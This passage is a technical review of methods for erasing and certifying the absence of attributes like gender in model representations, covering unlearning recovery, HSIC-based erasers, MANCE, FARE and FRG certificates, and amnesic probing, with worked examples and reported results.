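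That training pushed the model directly towards the erased objects, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge had survived the erasure. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using small two-layer networks. They trained each network on a logical formula with several clauses, then made it unlearn one clause. Next, they fine-tuned it only on examples of the other clauses, which could not teach it the missing one. The clause still came back in 83% of runs for one unlearning method and 46% for another.

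A third method trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the forgotten clause, so it does not start from the old weights. After this method, training on unrelated data never brought the clause back. The other two methods had barely changed the weights, and further training moved the weights back along nearly the same line.

An erased input attribute is easier to recover than an unlearned fact in one way and harder in another. An unlearned fact can return without new training data on it only if it survives somewhere in the weights, whereas each new CV carries information about the applicant's gender, so a model can compute it again even if the last edit left no trace of it. But a projection destroys part of the vector it edits, and no amount of training can recover that part from the edited vector alone. An unlearning method may only have suppressed what the weights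 still contain.

### Did the attribute survive, or did the model compute it again?

When a probe finds gender in a layer after the one where it was erased, the firm needs to know where it came from. Zhang and colleagues point out that their probes cannot show whether AION-1 rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one. But because they edited every token and the later blocks received no other input, the edited vectors together must still have contained the information about spatial extent.

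If the firm edits only some tokens, it can use a swap to find where any remaining gender information comes from. It takes a woman's CV and a man's CV with the same occupation and a similar layout, and runs both through the model with the eraser in place. At the edited layer, it keeps the woman's vectors for the edited tokens and replaces all the others with the man's. It then runs the remaining layers and applies a probe trained on unswapped runs. If the probe mostly predicts "woman" over many pairs, gender survived in the edited vectors. If it mostly predicts "man", later layers took gender from the unedited tokens. A result near 50% is ambiguous, because the mixture may have disrupted the model's processing, or gender may depend on combining both sets of tokens.

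To check whether anything survived the erasure, the firm could adapt the test that Kodama and colleagues used and fine-tune the erased model on text that carries no information about gender. If probes then read gender from CVs better than before, the model cannot have learned to represent it from the new data. But even a network with random weights preserves some information about its inputs, as the X-ray experiments showed, so the firm would need to give the same training to a comparison network that had never learned to represent gender. Only a larger improvement in the erased model than in the comparison network would suggest that something had survived.

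Gender is present in the later layer however it got there, so the firm cannot claim that the model doesn't represent it. The right remedy depends on the source. If a trace survived in the edited vectors, the firm needs a stronger eraser. If the information came from other tokens, it needs to edit the model in more places. If the model relearned gender during fine-tuning, the firm has to repeat both the erasure and the tests after every update.

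## Do nonlinear erasure methods close the gap?

Nonlinear erasure methods close much of the gap that linear erasure leaves. The best of them reduce a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender to within a few points of the majority baseline, and sometimes to the baseline itself. But none of them proves that the attribute is absent, and some of the scores at the baseline come from probes that failed to learn.

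LEACE equalises only the groups' averages. To remove an attribute completely, a method has to make the groups' whole distributions equal, which requires a way to measure how different they are.

### Measuring every kind of dependence

The usual measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of people. If representations carry information about gender, two people of the same gender will tend to have more similar representations than two people of different genders. A function called a kernel scores how similar two representations are. A second kernel scores how similar two attribute values are, for example 1 for the same gender and 0 otherwise. Akbari and colleagues give this estimate for n people:

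HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

K is the table of similarities between representations, L is the table of similarities between attribute values, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. The trace multiplies each entry of K by the matching centred entry of L and adds up the results. If there are as many women as men, the formula simplifies to a comparison of two averages, counting each person as similar to themselves:

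HSIC = ¼ × (average similarity of same-gender pairs − average similarity of different-gender pairs)

The kernel determines what HSIC can detect. In the earlier four-cluster example, women's CVs lie around (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and men's around (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Suppose every CV lies at the centre of its cluster. A linear kernel multiplies the matching numbers of two vectors and adds the products. Two women's CVs score 8 if they share a cluster and −8 if they don't, so their average score is 0. A woman's CV and a man's always score 0, so HSIC is 0. With this kernel, HSIC only measures covariance, which LEACE already removes.

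A Gaussian kernel scores similarity by distance. With the kernel exp(−d²/16), where d is the distance between two vectors, two women score 1 if they share a cluster and 0.14 if they don't, for an average of 0.57. A woman and a man always score 0.37. With this kernel, HSIC is about 0.05, so it detects the dependence that the linear kernel missed. With unlimited data, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

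A small HSIC is harder to interpret than an HSIC of zero because, as Simai and colleagues prove, shrinking a representation pushes HSIC towards zero without removing any information. Dividing every number in the four-cluster example by ten makes HSIC about 4,000 times smaller, but a classifier could still identify everyone's gender. To prevent this, Simai and colleagues rescale every vector to the same length before computing HSIC.

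### Why one feature space is not enough

Some earlier methods, such as the kernelised versions of R-LACE and SAL, compute a fixed set of nonlinear features from each representation and then erase the attribute linearly from those features. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops only classifiers that are linear in the same features from recovering the attribute.

The four clusters show why. Suppose the features are h₁, h₂ and their product, h₁h₂, which is 4 for every woman and −4 for every man. Neither h₁ nor h₂ covaries with gender, so linear erasure deletes only the product. After erasure, no linear classifier on the three features can beat a constant guess under a standard loss, but a neural network can multiply h₁ by h₂ and recover gender perfectly.

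Adding more features doesn't solve the problem in general, because another classifier can compute new combinations of whatever remains. According to Akbari and colleagues, the approach would guarantee independence only if the features were roughly normally distributed.

### Training an eraser to lower the dependence

Newer methods apply the kernel to the erased representation, so they penalise any dependence that a kernel can still detect after the erasure. Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues developed, works in rounds of two steps:

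1. It trains an encoder, a small neural network, to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute. The same training raises the HSIC between the output and the information to keep, which is the original representation, the current round's input and, if the developer has them, task labels such as profession.
2. It looks for functions of the encoder's output that covary most with the information to keep, allowing only functions that have no covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

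The second step makes useful information more prominent, so the next encoder is less likely to discard it. A single round would tend to lose weaker signals, because HSIC combines all the dependence into one number, which training can raise by favouring the strongest signals.

On BERT's representations, the best earlier methods left probe accuracy 8 to 12 points above the baseline for gender in Bias in Bios and race in the two DIAL tasks. Obliviator brought it down to about the baseline on all three datasets. But Simai and colleagues report that on Bias in Bios, by the time gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, profession accuracy had fallen from about 80% to 56%, or to 61% if Obliviator could use profession labels.

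Density matching has the same goal but uses a simpler eraser. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train a projection to match the groups' distributions, using a measure proportional to HSIC for a binary attribute. A projection can only delete directions, so it may have to delete many. Keeping 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions reduced gender accuracy to 54.1%, against a baseline of 53.5%, but it also reduced profession accuracy from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions gave 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. On a balanced version of DIAL, probes still predicted race with about 57% accuracy when only 15 dimensions remained.

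### Removing what a probe finds

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, uses a probe to guide the erasure. It assumes that natural representations fill only a small, structured part of the space, and that an edit does less damage to other information if it stays within that part. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a neural network trained to predict the attribute from the current representations. MANCE retrains this network from scratch every eight rounds.
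2. For each representation, find the direction in which a small change would most affect the network's prediction.
3. Find the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary, and keep only the part of the change that lies along those directions.
4. Move the representation along the resulting direction by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds. A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances and covariances differ most. The deletion step addresses cases like the earlier one, where women's and men's values had the same average but variances of 9 and 1.

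Avitan and colleagues compared erasers on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from each model's middle layer: gender in biographies, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. In each of the 39 resulting settings, they used a newly trained neural network to measure leakage and another probe to measure accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession. The table shows the results when control accuracy could fall by at most three points. "At chance" means within half a point of the baseline.

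| Method | Mean leakage (points) | Settings at chance | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 | 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 | 39 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 20 | 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 | 37 |
| MANCE++ without the neighbour constraint | 9.8 | 11 | 30 |

The last row supports the idea behind the method. With the same preparation and a similar average step size, edits in unrestricted directions left much more leakage and exceeded the damage limit more often.

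Each average covers only the settings in which the method stayed within the limit, so a method can improve its average by failing on the hard cases. A second experiment, on 40 face attributes, shows that this can be misleading. When the five control attributes were those most correlated with the target and could lose at most one point of accuracy, mean leakage was 0.0 for Obliviator over 2 of the 40 attributes, 0.5 for MANCE++ over 19, and 5.8 for INLP over all 40.

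The same study also reports two mean leakages for Obliviator on the language models, 4.0 over all 39 settings in one table and 0.0 over 13 settings in another. Obliviator reached chance in 13 settings, so the second mean may include only those.

MANCE++ is missing results for two settings in the language-model comparison, but that does not explain its lead. If it had leaked as much in those two settings as LEACE did on average, its average leakage would still have been only about one point.

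Gender is the hardest of the three concepts to erase without damage, because it is correlated with profession. After LEACE, the neural network predicted gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, against a baseline of 53.9%. Deleting the two variance directions lowered its accuracy to 68.7%. Sycophancy, which accounts for about a third of the 39 settings, was easy to erase, and the same two steps left only 0.3 points of leakage.

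When profession accuracy was allowed to fall by at most one point, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of five points, it did so in 12, and profession accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. Obliviator did not reduce gender prediction to chance in any model under either limit. In Mistral-7B, for example, it left 24.6 points of leakage, compared with 31.2 for LEACE. Obliviator had reached the baseline in its developers' tests, but those tests allowed it to remove much more information about profession.

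MANCE++ is also more awkward to use than LEACE, which applies one formula to every vector. To process a new CV, the firm would have to keep a store of unedited representations and search it for neighbours. That store would still contain the information about gender that the firm wanted to remove.

### Keeping everything except the attribute

The most direct way to preserve other information is to require that the original representation can be rebuilt from the erased one. Simai and colleagues do this with a conditional autoencoder made of two small neural networks. The encoder turns a representation into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder predicts the original representation from the code and the person's gender. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and gender.

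The decoder receives gender separately, so the code only needs to contain the remaining information. After training, the firm would keep only the encoder and use its code as the erased representation. The firm would need gender labels for training but not for new applicants.

On BERT's representations of the biographies, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56% or 61%, so at least 13 points of its loss were avoidable. Gender accuracy was 0.6 to 3.1 points above the baseline with the three kinds of classifier compared earlier. Each result comes from the best of five training runs, chosen for its trade-off between leakage and task accuracy, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

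Simai and colleagues also prove a theorem about the ideal case. Let X be the original representation, A the attribute and Z the code. They assume that X is a one-to-one function of A and a hidden factor U, which stands for everything else about the person, and that U is independent of A. They state the theorem for variables with discrete values. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly from Z and A, and Z is independent of A, then

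I(X; Z) = H(X | A) = H(U)

The left side is the information the code keeps about the original representation. H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the representation that remains for someone who knows the attribute. No other code computed from X and independent of A can keep more.

This follows because, for any code Z that is independent of A, the information kept about the representation X equals H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A). The second term is the uncertainty about X that remains given both the code and the attribute, and it is zero when reconstruction is perfect.

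The theorem shows that reconstruction is the right goal for preserving information. It assumes independence, so it cannot show that the method erases gender. Training only lowers an estimate of HSIC on a finite sample, and Simai and colleagues say that training may not reach the ideal conditions. They also bound how much of U is lost when reconstruction is imperfect, but that bound does not concern erasure.

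### How much information must erasure cost?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives the same limit, H(X | A), assuming that there are finitely many possible representations and that none occurs in more than one group. It does not assume a hidden factor that is independent of the attribute.

Suppose the firm's model can produce 1,024 equally likely vectors, of which 512 occur only for women and 512 only for men. Identifying one of them takes 10 bits, or 9 for someone who already knows the applicant's gender, so perfect erasure can keep at most 9 of the 10 bits. The firm can reach this limit by pairing each woman's vector with a man's and giving both the same code, which identifies the pair but contains no information about gender.

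If the firm wants to keep more than 9 bits, it has to leak some information about gender. The total information in a code is the information it carries about gender plus whatever else it reveals about the vector, and the second part cannot exceed H(X | A). Therefore

I(Z; A) ≥ I(Z; X) − H(X | A)

A code that keeps 9.5 bits leaks at least 0.5 bits. The firm could reach this minimum by pairing half of the vectors and giving each of the others its own code. Anyone with a list of the codes could then identify the gender of half the applicants with certainty and would have to guess for the rest, which gives 75% accuracy.

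For a binary attribute, the unavoidable loss is at most one bit per person. But this limit doesn't account for how useful each bit is. Pairing a female surgeon with a male nurse keeps as many bits as pairing her with a male surgeon, even though pairing her with the nurse hides both people's professions.

The limit is also harder to reach with real data. If the groups' probabilities do not match up in this way, no pairing reaches 9 bits, and the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* has to assign some codes at random. The method also requires each group's distribution. For real representations, the developer has to estimate these distributions from a sample, so perfect erasure is no longer strictly guaranteed.

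### When gender and profession are correlated

If gender and profession are correlated, the firm cannot erase gender perfectly and keep profession intact. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons and the rest are nurses. The firm can pair the female surgeons with male surgeons, who make up 20% of the men, and the male nurses, another 20%, with female nurses. The remaining 60% of men are surgeons and the remaining women are nurses, so each of these pairs contains one surgeon and one nurse. A classifier that predicts profession from the code can be right about everyone in the first two sets of pairs but only half of the people in the third, so it can be at most 70% accurate.

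No other code that is independent of gender can do better. Any classifier that uses such a code must label the same share of men and women as surgeons, although the true shares differ by 60 percentage points. Its error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 60%, an average of at least 30%.

The autoencoder's theorem assumes that U is independent of the attribute. Profession would be part of U, so its correlation with the attribute violates that assumption. Simai and colleagues tested this case with artificial data in which U consists of three numbers and the attribute depends on the first to a varying degree. Probes stayed near chance on the attribute at every level of dependence. The code kept the other two numbers almost perfectly but lost more of the first as the dependence grew. Training therefore kept the attribute out of the code by also removing useful information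 correlated with it.

Akbari and colleagues found a similar loss when they made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in a sample of tweets. Erasing race then removed more of the information about sentiment. They attribute part of this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of HSIC.

The correlation is weaker in Bias in Bios, where occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. With the autoencoder on Llama-3.2-1B, gender accuracy was similar, at about 63%, when profession accuracy stayed at about 81%, close to its original 83%. Probes may therefore have been predicting gender largely from profession. To bring gender accuracy closer to the baseline, the firm would probably have to accept more errors about applicants' professions.

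### What does a score at chance prove?

A chance-level probe score is weaker evidence that information has been removed when the same kind of probe guided the erasure. MANCE repeatedly trains a neural network and edits the representations to weaken the information that network uses. A new neural network then measures the leakage. Because this network is new, it avoids the problem that Elazar and Goldberg found with an adversary that the encoder had learned to defeat. But it has the same limitations as the networks that guided the erasure, so any information about gender that remains after 60 rounds is likely to be hard for it to learn.

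The grader in Avitan and colleagues' comparison is also weaker than the networks inside MANCE. It has 128 hidden units and trains for 200 steps, while those networks have 512 hidden units and train for 800 steps.

In one of their results, the grader failed to detect gender information that was still present. For Gemma 3 12B, it predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy after LEACE, exactly the baseline, but with 60.6% accuracy after LEACE followed by the deletion of the two variance directions. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the information must have been there after LEACE alone. The first probe had failed to learn it, and the comparison counts this setting as being at chance.

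Simai and colleagues found a similar failure in an experiment on toxic text. New probes recovered toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from hidden states that an earlier method had edited to make toxic and non-toxic text look alike. They then applied a fixed transformation that reverses the edit, and new probes reached 84.9%. A fixed transformation cannot add information about toxicity either, so the first probes had missed much of the information still in the edited states.

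The autoencoder's scores are better evidence, because it is trained to lower HSIC and then tested with several kinds of classifier. For race, erasure reduced HSIC on held-out tweets at least 84-fold for the mention task and 67-fold for sentiment, but HSIC still showed dependence in at least half of the larger samples under the shuffled-label test described earlier. Those codes therefore still contain information about race, even where a neural network scores only one point above the baseline. Simai and colleagues do not report this test for gender.

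If the firm used MANCE++ and wanted to claim that classifiers other than such networks also cannot recover gender, it would need to test with classifiers that played no part in the erasure, such as support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. It would also need more labelled CVs than the eraser had.

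## Can absence be proved against every possible classifier?

No sample can prove that an attribute is exactly absent, because any finite test could miss a small enough difference between the groups. But a developer can prove, at a stated level of confidence, that no classifier can distinguish the groups by more than a stated amount. The method that does this without assumptions about the classifier reduces each person's representation to one of a few possible values, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

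### One number for every classifier

Suppose the firm computes a representation of each CV, and a classifier then decides who gets an interview. Whatever the classifier's design, its decisions amount to a set E of representations that lead to an invitation. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable answers, here |P(E | woman) − P(E | man)|. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' representations is the largest value that this difference can take:

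TV = max over all sets E of |P(E | woman) − P(E | man)|

Deterministic classifiers correspond one-to-one with sets E, so TV is exactly the largest demographic parity gap that any of them can have. A classifier that decides partly at random cannot exceed TV, because its gap is an average of the gaps of deterministic classifiers.

TV also limits how accurately anyone can guess gender from the representations. Balanced accuracy is the average of a guesser's accuracy on women and on men. If someone guesses "woman" for representations in E and "man" for the rest, their balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the share of women's representations in E and the share of men's. This is the same equation used earlier to bound linear classifiers' decisions. Here E can have any shape, so the highest possible balanced accuracy is ½ + ½TV, which equals ½ only when the attribute is absent.

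### An example with four cells

Suppose the firm's system sorts every CV into one of four cells and passes on only the cell number. The groups are distributed as follows:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Men | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% |

With a finite number of cells, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05. No classifier that sees only the cell number can invite women and men at rates more than five percentage points apart. A classifier that invites only cell 1 reaches this limit, inviting 30% of women and 25% of men. Nobody can guess gender from the cell with a balanced accuracy above 52.5%. These limits hold for every possible classifier that sees only the cell number, because there are only 16 ways to choose which cells to invite.

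### The original proposal

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the idea of certifying a dataset by showing that nobody can predict the protected attribute from it. Disparate impact is the American legal term for a selection process that looks neutral but has widely different outcomes for different groups. The team used a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that a minority's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's.

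Suppose a classifier selects a fraction β of the minority and only just breaks the 80% rule. It then selects β/0.8, or 1.25β, of the majority. The gap between the two rates is 0.25β, so its decisions predict group membership with a balanced accuracy of ½ + β/8. If no classifier can predict the group that well, no classifier that selects at least β of the minority can break the rule. This limit on balanced accuracy is 55% when β is 40%, but 50.5% when β is 4%, which is very hard to certify.

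TV therefore limits the difference between two selection rates much better than it limits their ratio. In the four-cell example, a classifier that invites only cell 3 invites 20% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of 80%. A different encoder with the same TV could have a cell that contains 5% of the men and no women. If a classifier invited only that cell, the ratio would be zero.

Feldman and colleagues certify a dataset by training a classifier to predict the attribute and checking that its balanced accuracy stays below the limit. Their proof assumes that this is the best possible classifier. In their experiments they used logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes, on records of 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, 1,000 German borrowers and 48,842 American adults. The certified datasets met the 80% rule, apart from a few that narrowly missed it. But none of the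 three classifiers is known to be the best possible, so a better one might exceed the limit on a certified dataset, just as a better probe might find an attribute that another probe missed.

### Why samples of raw activations are not enough

A probe can only show that TV is at least a certain size. If the probe's balanced accuracy on a large held-out sample is 60%, TV is at least about 20 points. A certificate needs an upper limit on TV, and without further assumptions, no realistic sample provides one for vectors of thousands of numbers.

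Suppose the firm keeps only 30 of the 3,072 numbers in a vector and records only whether each is high or low. There are still about a billion possible patterns, which we can take to be equally common. In one model, gender is independent of the pattern, so TV is 0. In another, a coin flip assigned each pattern to one gender, so TV is 1 and anyone with the full list of assignments could identify everybody's gender. A sample of 10,000 CVs has only about a 5% chance of containing the same pattern twice. Without a repeat, both models produce a list of different patterns with random genders, so no test can distinguish them. Real models are surely less arbitrary than the second one, but a certificate that relied on this would depend on an assumption about how models encode gender.

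Using few cells avoids the problem. Suppose women and men have identical distributions, all cells are equally common, and the firm compares 1,000 women with 1,000 men. Chance alone will produce an average measured TV of about 3 points with four cells, 12 points with 50 cells and 52 points with 1,000 cells.

### FARE's encoder and its bound

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) built a method on this principle in *FARE*. They argue that earlier guarantees were not usable in practice. Many bounded the gap by a quantity nobody can compute, such as the accuracy of the best possible adversary, so researchers used a trained network's accuracy instead. Others assumed a particular data distribution or covered only some kinds of classifier.

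FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by asking a series of questions, such as whether someone is over 24. An ordinary tree chooses questions that separate people with different task labels, for example high and low earners. It measures how mixed a cell is by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one label. Impurity is 0 if everyone in the cell has the same label and 0.5 if the labels are evenly split. FARE instead chooses the questions that minimise

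(1 − γ) × (impurity of the task label) + γ × (0.5 − impurity of the protected attribute)

Raising γ from near 0 to near 1 shifts the priority from accuracy to cells in which the protected groups are evenly mixed. Everyone in a cell then receives the same representation, made up of the typical feature values of the cell's training examples.

The bound starts from a formula for the best possible balanced accuracy:

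sum over cells of P(cell) × max[P(woman | cell) / 2P(woman), P(man | cell) / 2P(man)]

FARE replaces each unknown quantity with a cautious estimate, in three steps:

1. From the training data, it computes a confidence interval for the overall shares of women and men.
2. From data that played no part in building the tree, it computes the highest plausible shares of women and men in each cell. Together with the first step, this limits the value of the maximum for every cell.
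3. From a further set of data, it averages these limits over the people in the sample and adds an allowance for sampling error.

The three steps have error probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the limit holds with at least 95% confidence. It requires the samples to be independent draws from the population, but it holds for any population distribution and any classifier.

If the shares in the four-cell example are estimates, sampling error makes the certified gap much larger than the measured five points. The table gives the limits for samples that are half women, with a separate sample of the stated size for each of FARE's steps. The last column uses a simpler method, in which the firm measures the gap for each way of splitting the cells into invited and rejected, then adds a margin that allows for seven comparisons. Four cells allow only seven splits if one ignores which side gets the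 invitations.

| CVs in each sample | FARE's limit on the gap | Limit from checking the seven splits |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25 points | 11 points |
| 20,000 | 11 points | 6.9 points |
| 200,000 | 6.9 points | 5.6 points |

Some of the looseness in FARE's certificates therefore comes from its way of combining the errors, which a better statistical method could reduce.

### What FARE achieved

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on three datasets. Two contain US census records, about 184,000 from California and 1.6 million from the whole country. For both, the task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, and the protected attribute is sex. The third contains about 218,000 health records. Its task is to predict a score for the severity of a patient's illnesses, and the protected attribute is whether the patient is above or below 60.

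They also varied the maximum number of cells. The next table compares a setting that favours fairness with one that favours accuracy. The measured gap comes from a classifier trained for the task, and the certificate is the upper limit on the gap for any classifier.

| Maximum cells | Fair: accuracy | Fair: measured gap | Fair: certificate | Accurate: accuracy | Accurate: measured gap | Accurate: certificate |
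|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.6% | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.7 | 4.1 | 80.2% | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 77.4% | 0.8 | 7.2 | 81.0% | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 | 8.2 | 81.2% | 5.8 | 30.3 |

A certificate of 2.8 points means that no classifier can guess the attribute with a balanced accuracy above 51.4%. No probe can provide a result this strong, but accuracy was 7.7 points below the best figure in the table. The fair setting also set aside half of the training data for the certificate and required at least 1,000 people per cell, while the accurate setting set aside a tenth and required ten. Part of the difference between 8.2 and 30.3 therefore comes from having more data per cell.

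The certificates were weaker on the health data. For one representation, a classifier with 79.3% accuracy had a measured gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1. The team trained 24 more classifiers on this representation, half of them to predict the patient's age group, and none had a gap larger than the certificate. But a gap of 39.1 points would let a classifier predict the age group with a balanced accuracy of almost 70%, so the representation may still contain a lot of information about age. For each of five other medical tasks, the team picked the most accurate representation whose measured gap was at most 20 points. The certificates for these representations ranged from 48 to 73 points.

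Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the firm built many trees and published the lowest certificate it obtained, that certificate would be more likely to be wrong, unless the firm corrected for the search or certified the chosen tree again on new data.

### FRG and its successor

*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) introduced FRG, which does not restrict representations to a few cells. The developer first chooses the largest acceptable gap and the acceptable risk of error. FRG then trains an encoder on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the encoder fails, FRG returns "No Solution Found" rather than trying another on the same data, because with repeated attempts one would eventually pass by luck.

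The test relies on a theorem that a classifier can have a large gap only if the representation and the attribute share enough mutual information. Limiting the mutual information therefore limits the gap for every classifier, but the limit has to be very strict. On the Adult census dataset, a permitted gap of 20 points required an upper estimate of the mutual information to stay below about 0.0044. Encoders that passed produced gaps near zero and predicted income poorly. Luo and colleagues then relaxed the test. For a permitted gap of 8 points, they allowed a value of 0.32, over 70 times the strict limit for 20 points. The measured gaps still stayed within 8 points in at least 90% of runs, but the researchers acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer applies.

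*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a new version of FRG. It trains an adversary to predict the attribute, measures the adversary's gap on held-out data, and accepts the encoder if the top of the gap's confidence interval is within a chosen limit. On three datasets of census and health records, the gaps stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, even when the downstream task was to predict the protected attribute. The limits for gender were between 4 and 16 points. Luo and colleagues report that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the chosen limit.

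The new version gets these tighter figures by assuming that its adversary, a trained network, is the best possible one. Its developers state this assumption openly, but it would have failed badly for the networks in Akbari and colleagues' experiment, which missed an attribute that a support vector machine could predict with about 80% accuracy. With balanced groups, that accuracy corresponds to a gap of 60 points, yet a test that used one of those networks as its adversary would have accepted the encoder. The 2025 version of FRG therefore handles sampling error well but does not rule out a better classifier. The developers also retried the mutual-information test and again found it too loose to be practical.

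*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) penalises distance covariance, which, like HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. It proves, under several assumptions, that the dependence in the learned representation approaches that of the ideal solution to its training objective as the sample grows. That solution balances fairness against accuracy, so its dependence may not be zero.

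### The cost in accuracy

A low TV limits how accurate any classifier can be if the groups have different base rates, meaning the correct answer is "yes" more often for one group than the other. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates minus the demographic parity gap.

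Suppose the firm's records label 30% of women and 50% of men as suitable for interview, and the classifier invites a fraction w of women and m of men. Its error rate for women is at least |0.30 − w|, because each mistake changes the number of women invited by only one. For men it is at least |0.50 − m|. If w and m differ by at most 0.05, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.15, because the base rates differ by 0.20. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 7.5% or more. If TV is at most 0.05, this applies to every classifier that uses the representation. The earlier limit on predicting profession from a code that is independent of gender is the special case where TV is 0.

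The theorem gives a minimum error, and the actual error depends on how a developer reduces the gap. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict income on the Adult data, where the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, and used an adversary to hide gender. Without the adversary, the gap was 18.9 points and the error rates added up to 27.5%. With a strong adversary, the gap fell to 3.2 points and the sum rose only to 29.5%. Giving the adversary ten times as much weight in training reduced the gap by another 0.4 points but raised the sum to 36.0%.

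These errors are measured against the recorded labels. If past recruiters undervalued women, some of the errors would correct those recruiters' judgments, and Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may be desirable when the labels reflect discrimination. If the labels are right, the firm may instead prefer accuracy parity, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) suggests. Accuracy parity requires equal error rates for the groups and does not rule out a perfect classifier.

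### Conditions on the certificate

This kind of certificate applies to the population the sample came from. When Jovanović and colleagues built a tree from 2015 Californian data and evaluated it on 2016 data, the results were somewhat worse. A firm would need a new certificate if its applicants changed.

The sample also needs a correct label for everyone. If applicants who decline to state their gender write different CVs, the certificate does not cover them. Wrong labels can hide part of the gap, just as they can hide leakage from a probe, so the proof applies to the recorded labels, not to gender itself.

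The gap is only one measure of fairness, and it averages over all applicants. To limit the gap among suitable applicants, the firm would have to repeat the procedure using only their records. FARE supports this, but each subgroup has less data, so its certificate will usually be looser.

These experiments also do not include the activations of a language model. FARE and the 2025 version of FRG were tested on tables of personal records, and the 2023 version of FRG was also tested on images of faces. FARE's bound works for any encoder with a fixed set of outputs, so the firm could group its model's vectors into 50 clusters and base each decision on the cluster number alone, but every applicant in a cluster would then have to receive the same decision. Jovanović and colleagues tried clustering on the Californian data, with between 2 and 500 clusters, and got much worse results than with the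 tree because the clustering did not take the protected attribute into account. The certificate would cover only the cluster number, and the model's own vectors might still reveal the applicant's gender.

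## Can amnesic probing show that a model does not use an attribute?

Amnesic probing erases an attribute from a model's representations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. It can show that a model uses something linked to the attribute, but it is much worse at showing that the model uses nothing linked to it. When behaviour seems to stay the same, the erasure may have missed the information the model relies on, or the tester may have missed a change.

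A probe can read an attribute that the model does not use. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out that even a representation containing only features relevant to the task can reveal group membership, for instance if it records a disease more common in men.

### Removing grammar from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* tests use by removing a property and watching what happens:

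1. Choose a layer, run the inputs through the model up to that layer, and save the vectors.
2. Erase the property with INLP, stopping when a new linear probe scores within one point of the majority baseline.
3. Feed the edited vectors into the rest of the model without changing its weights.
4. Compare the new predictions with the original ones.

If the predictions get worse, the model was relying on something the erasure removed. The paper argues that if they barely change, the property does not contribute significantly to them.

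The team applied this to BERT's final layer, which predicts the word at each position. They removed six properties: each word's grammatical relation to another word (such as subject or object), its fine and coarse parts of speech, its named-entity label (such as person or place), whether a phrase starts at the word, and whether one ends there. The input included the words BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

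| Property | Labels | Probe accuracy (baseline) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After giving labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
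| Named entity | 19 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 2 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 2 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

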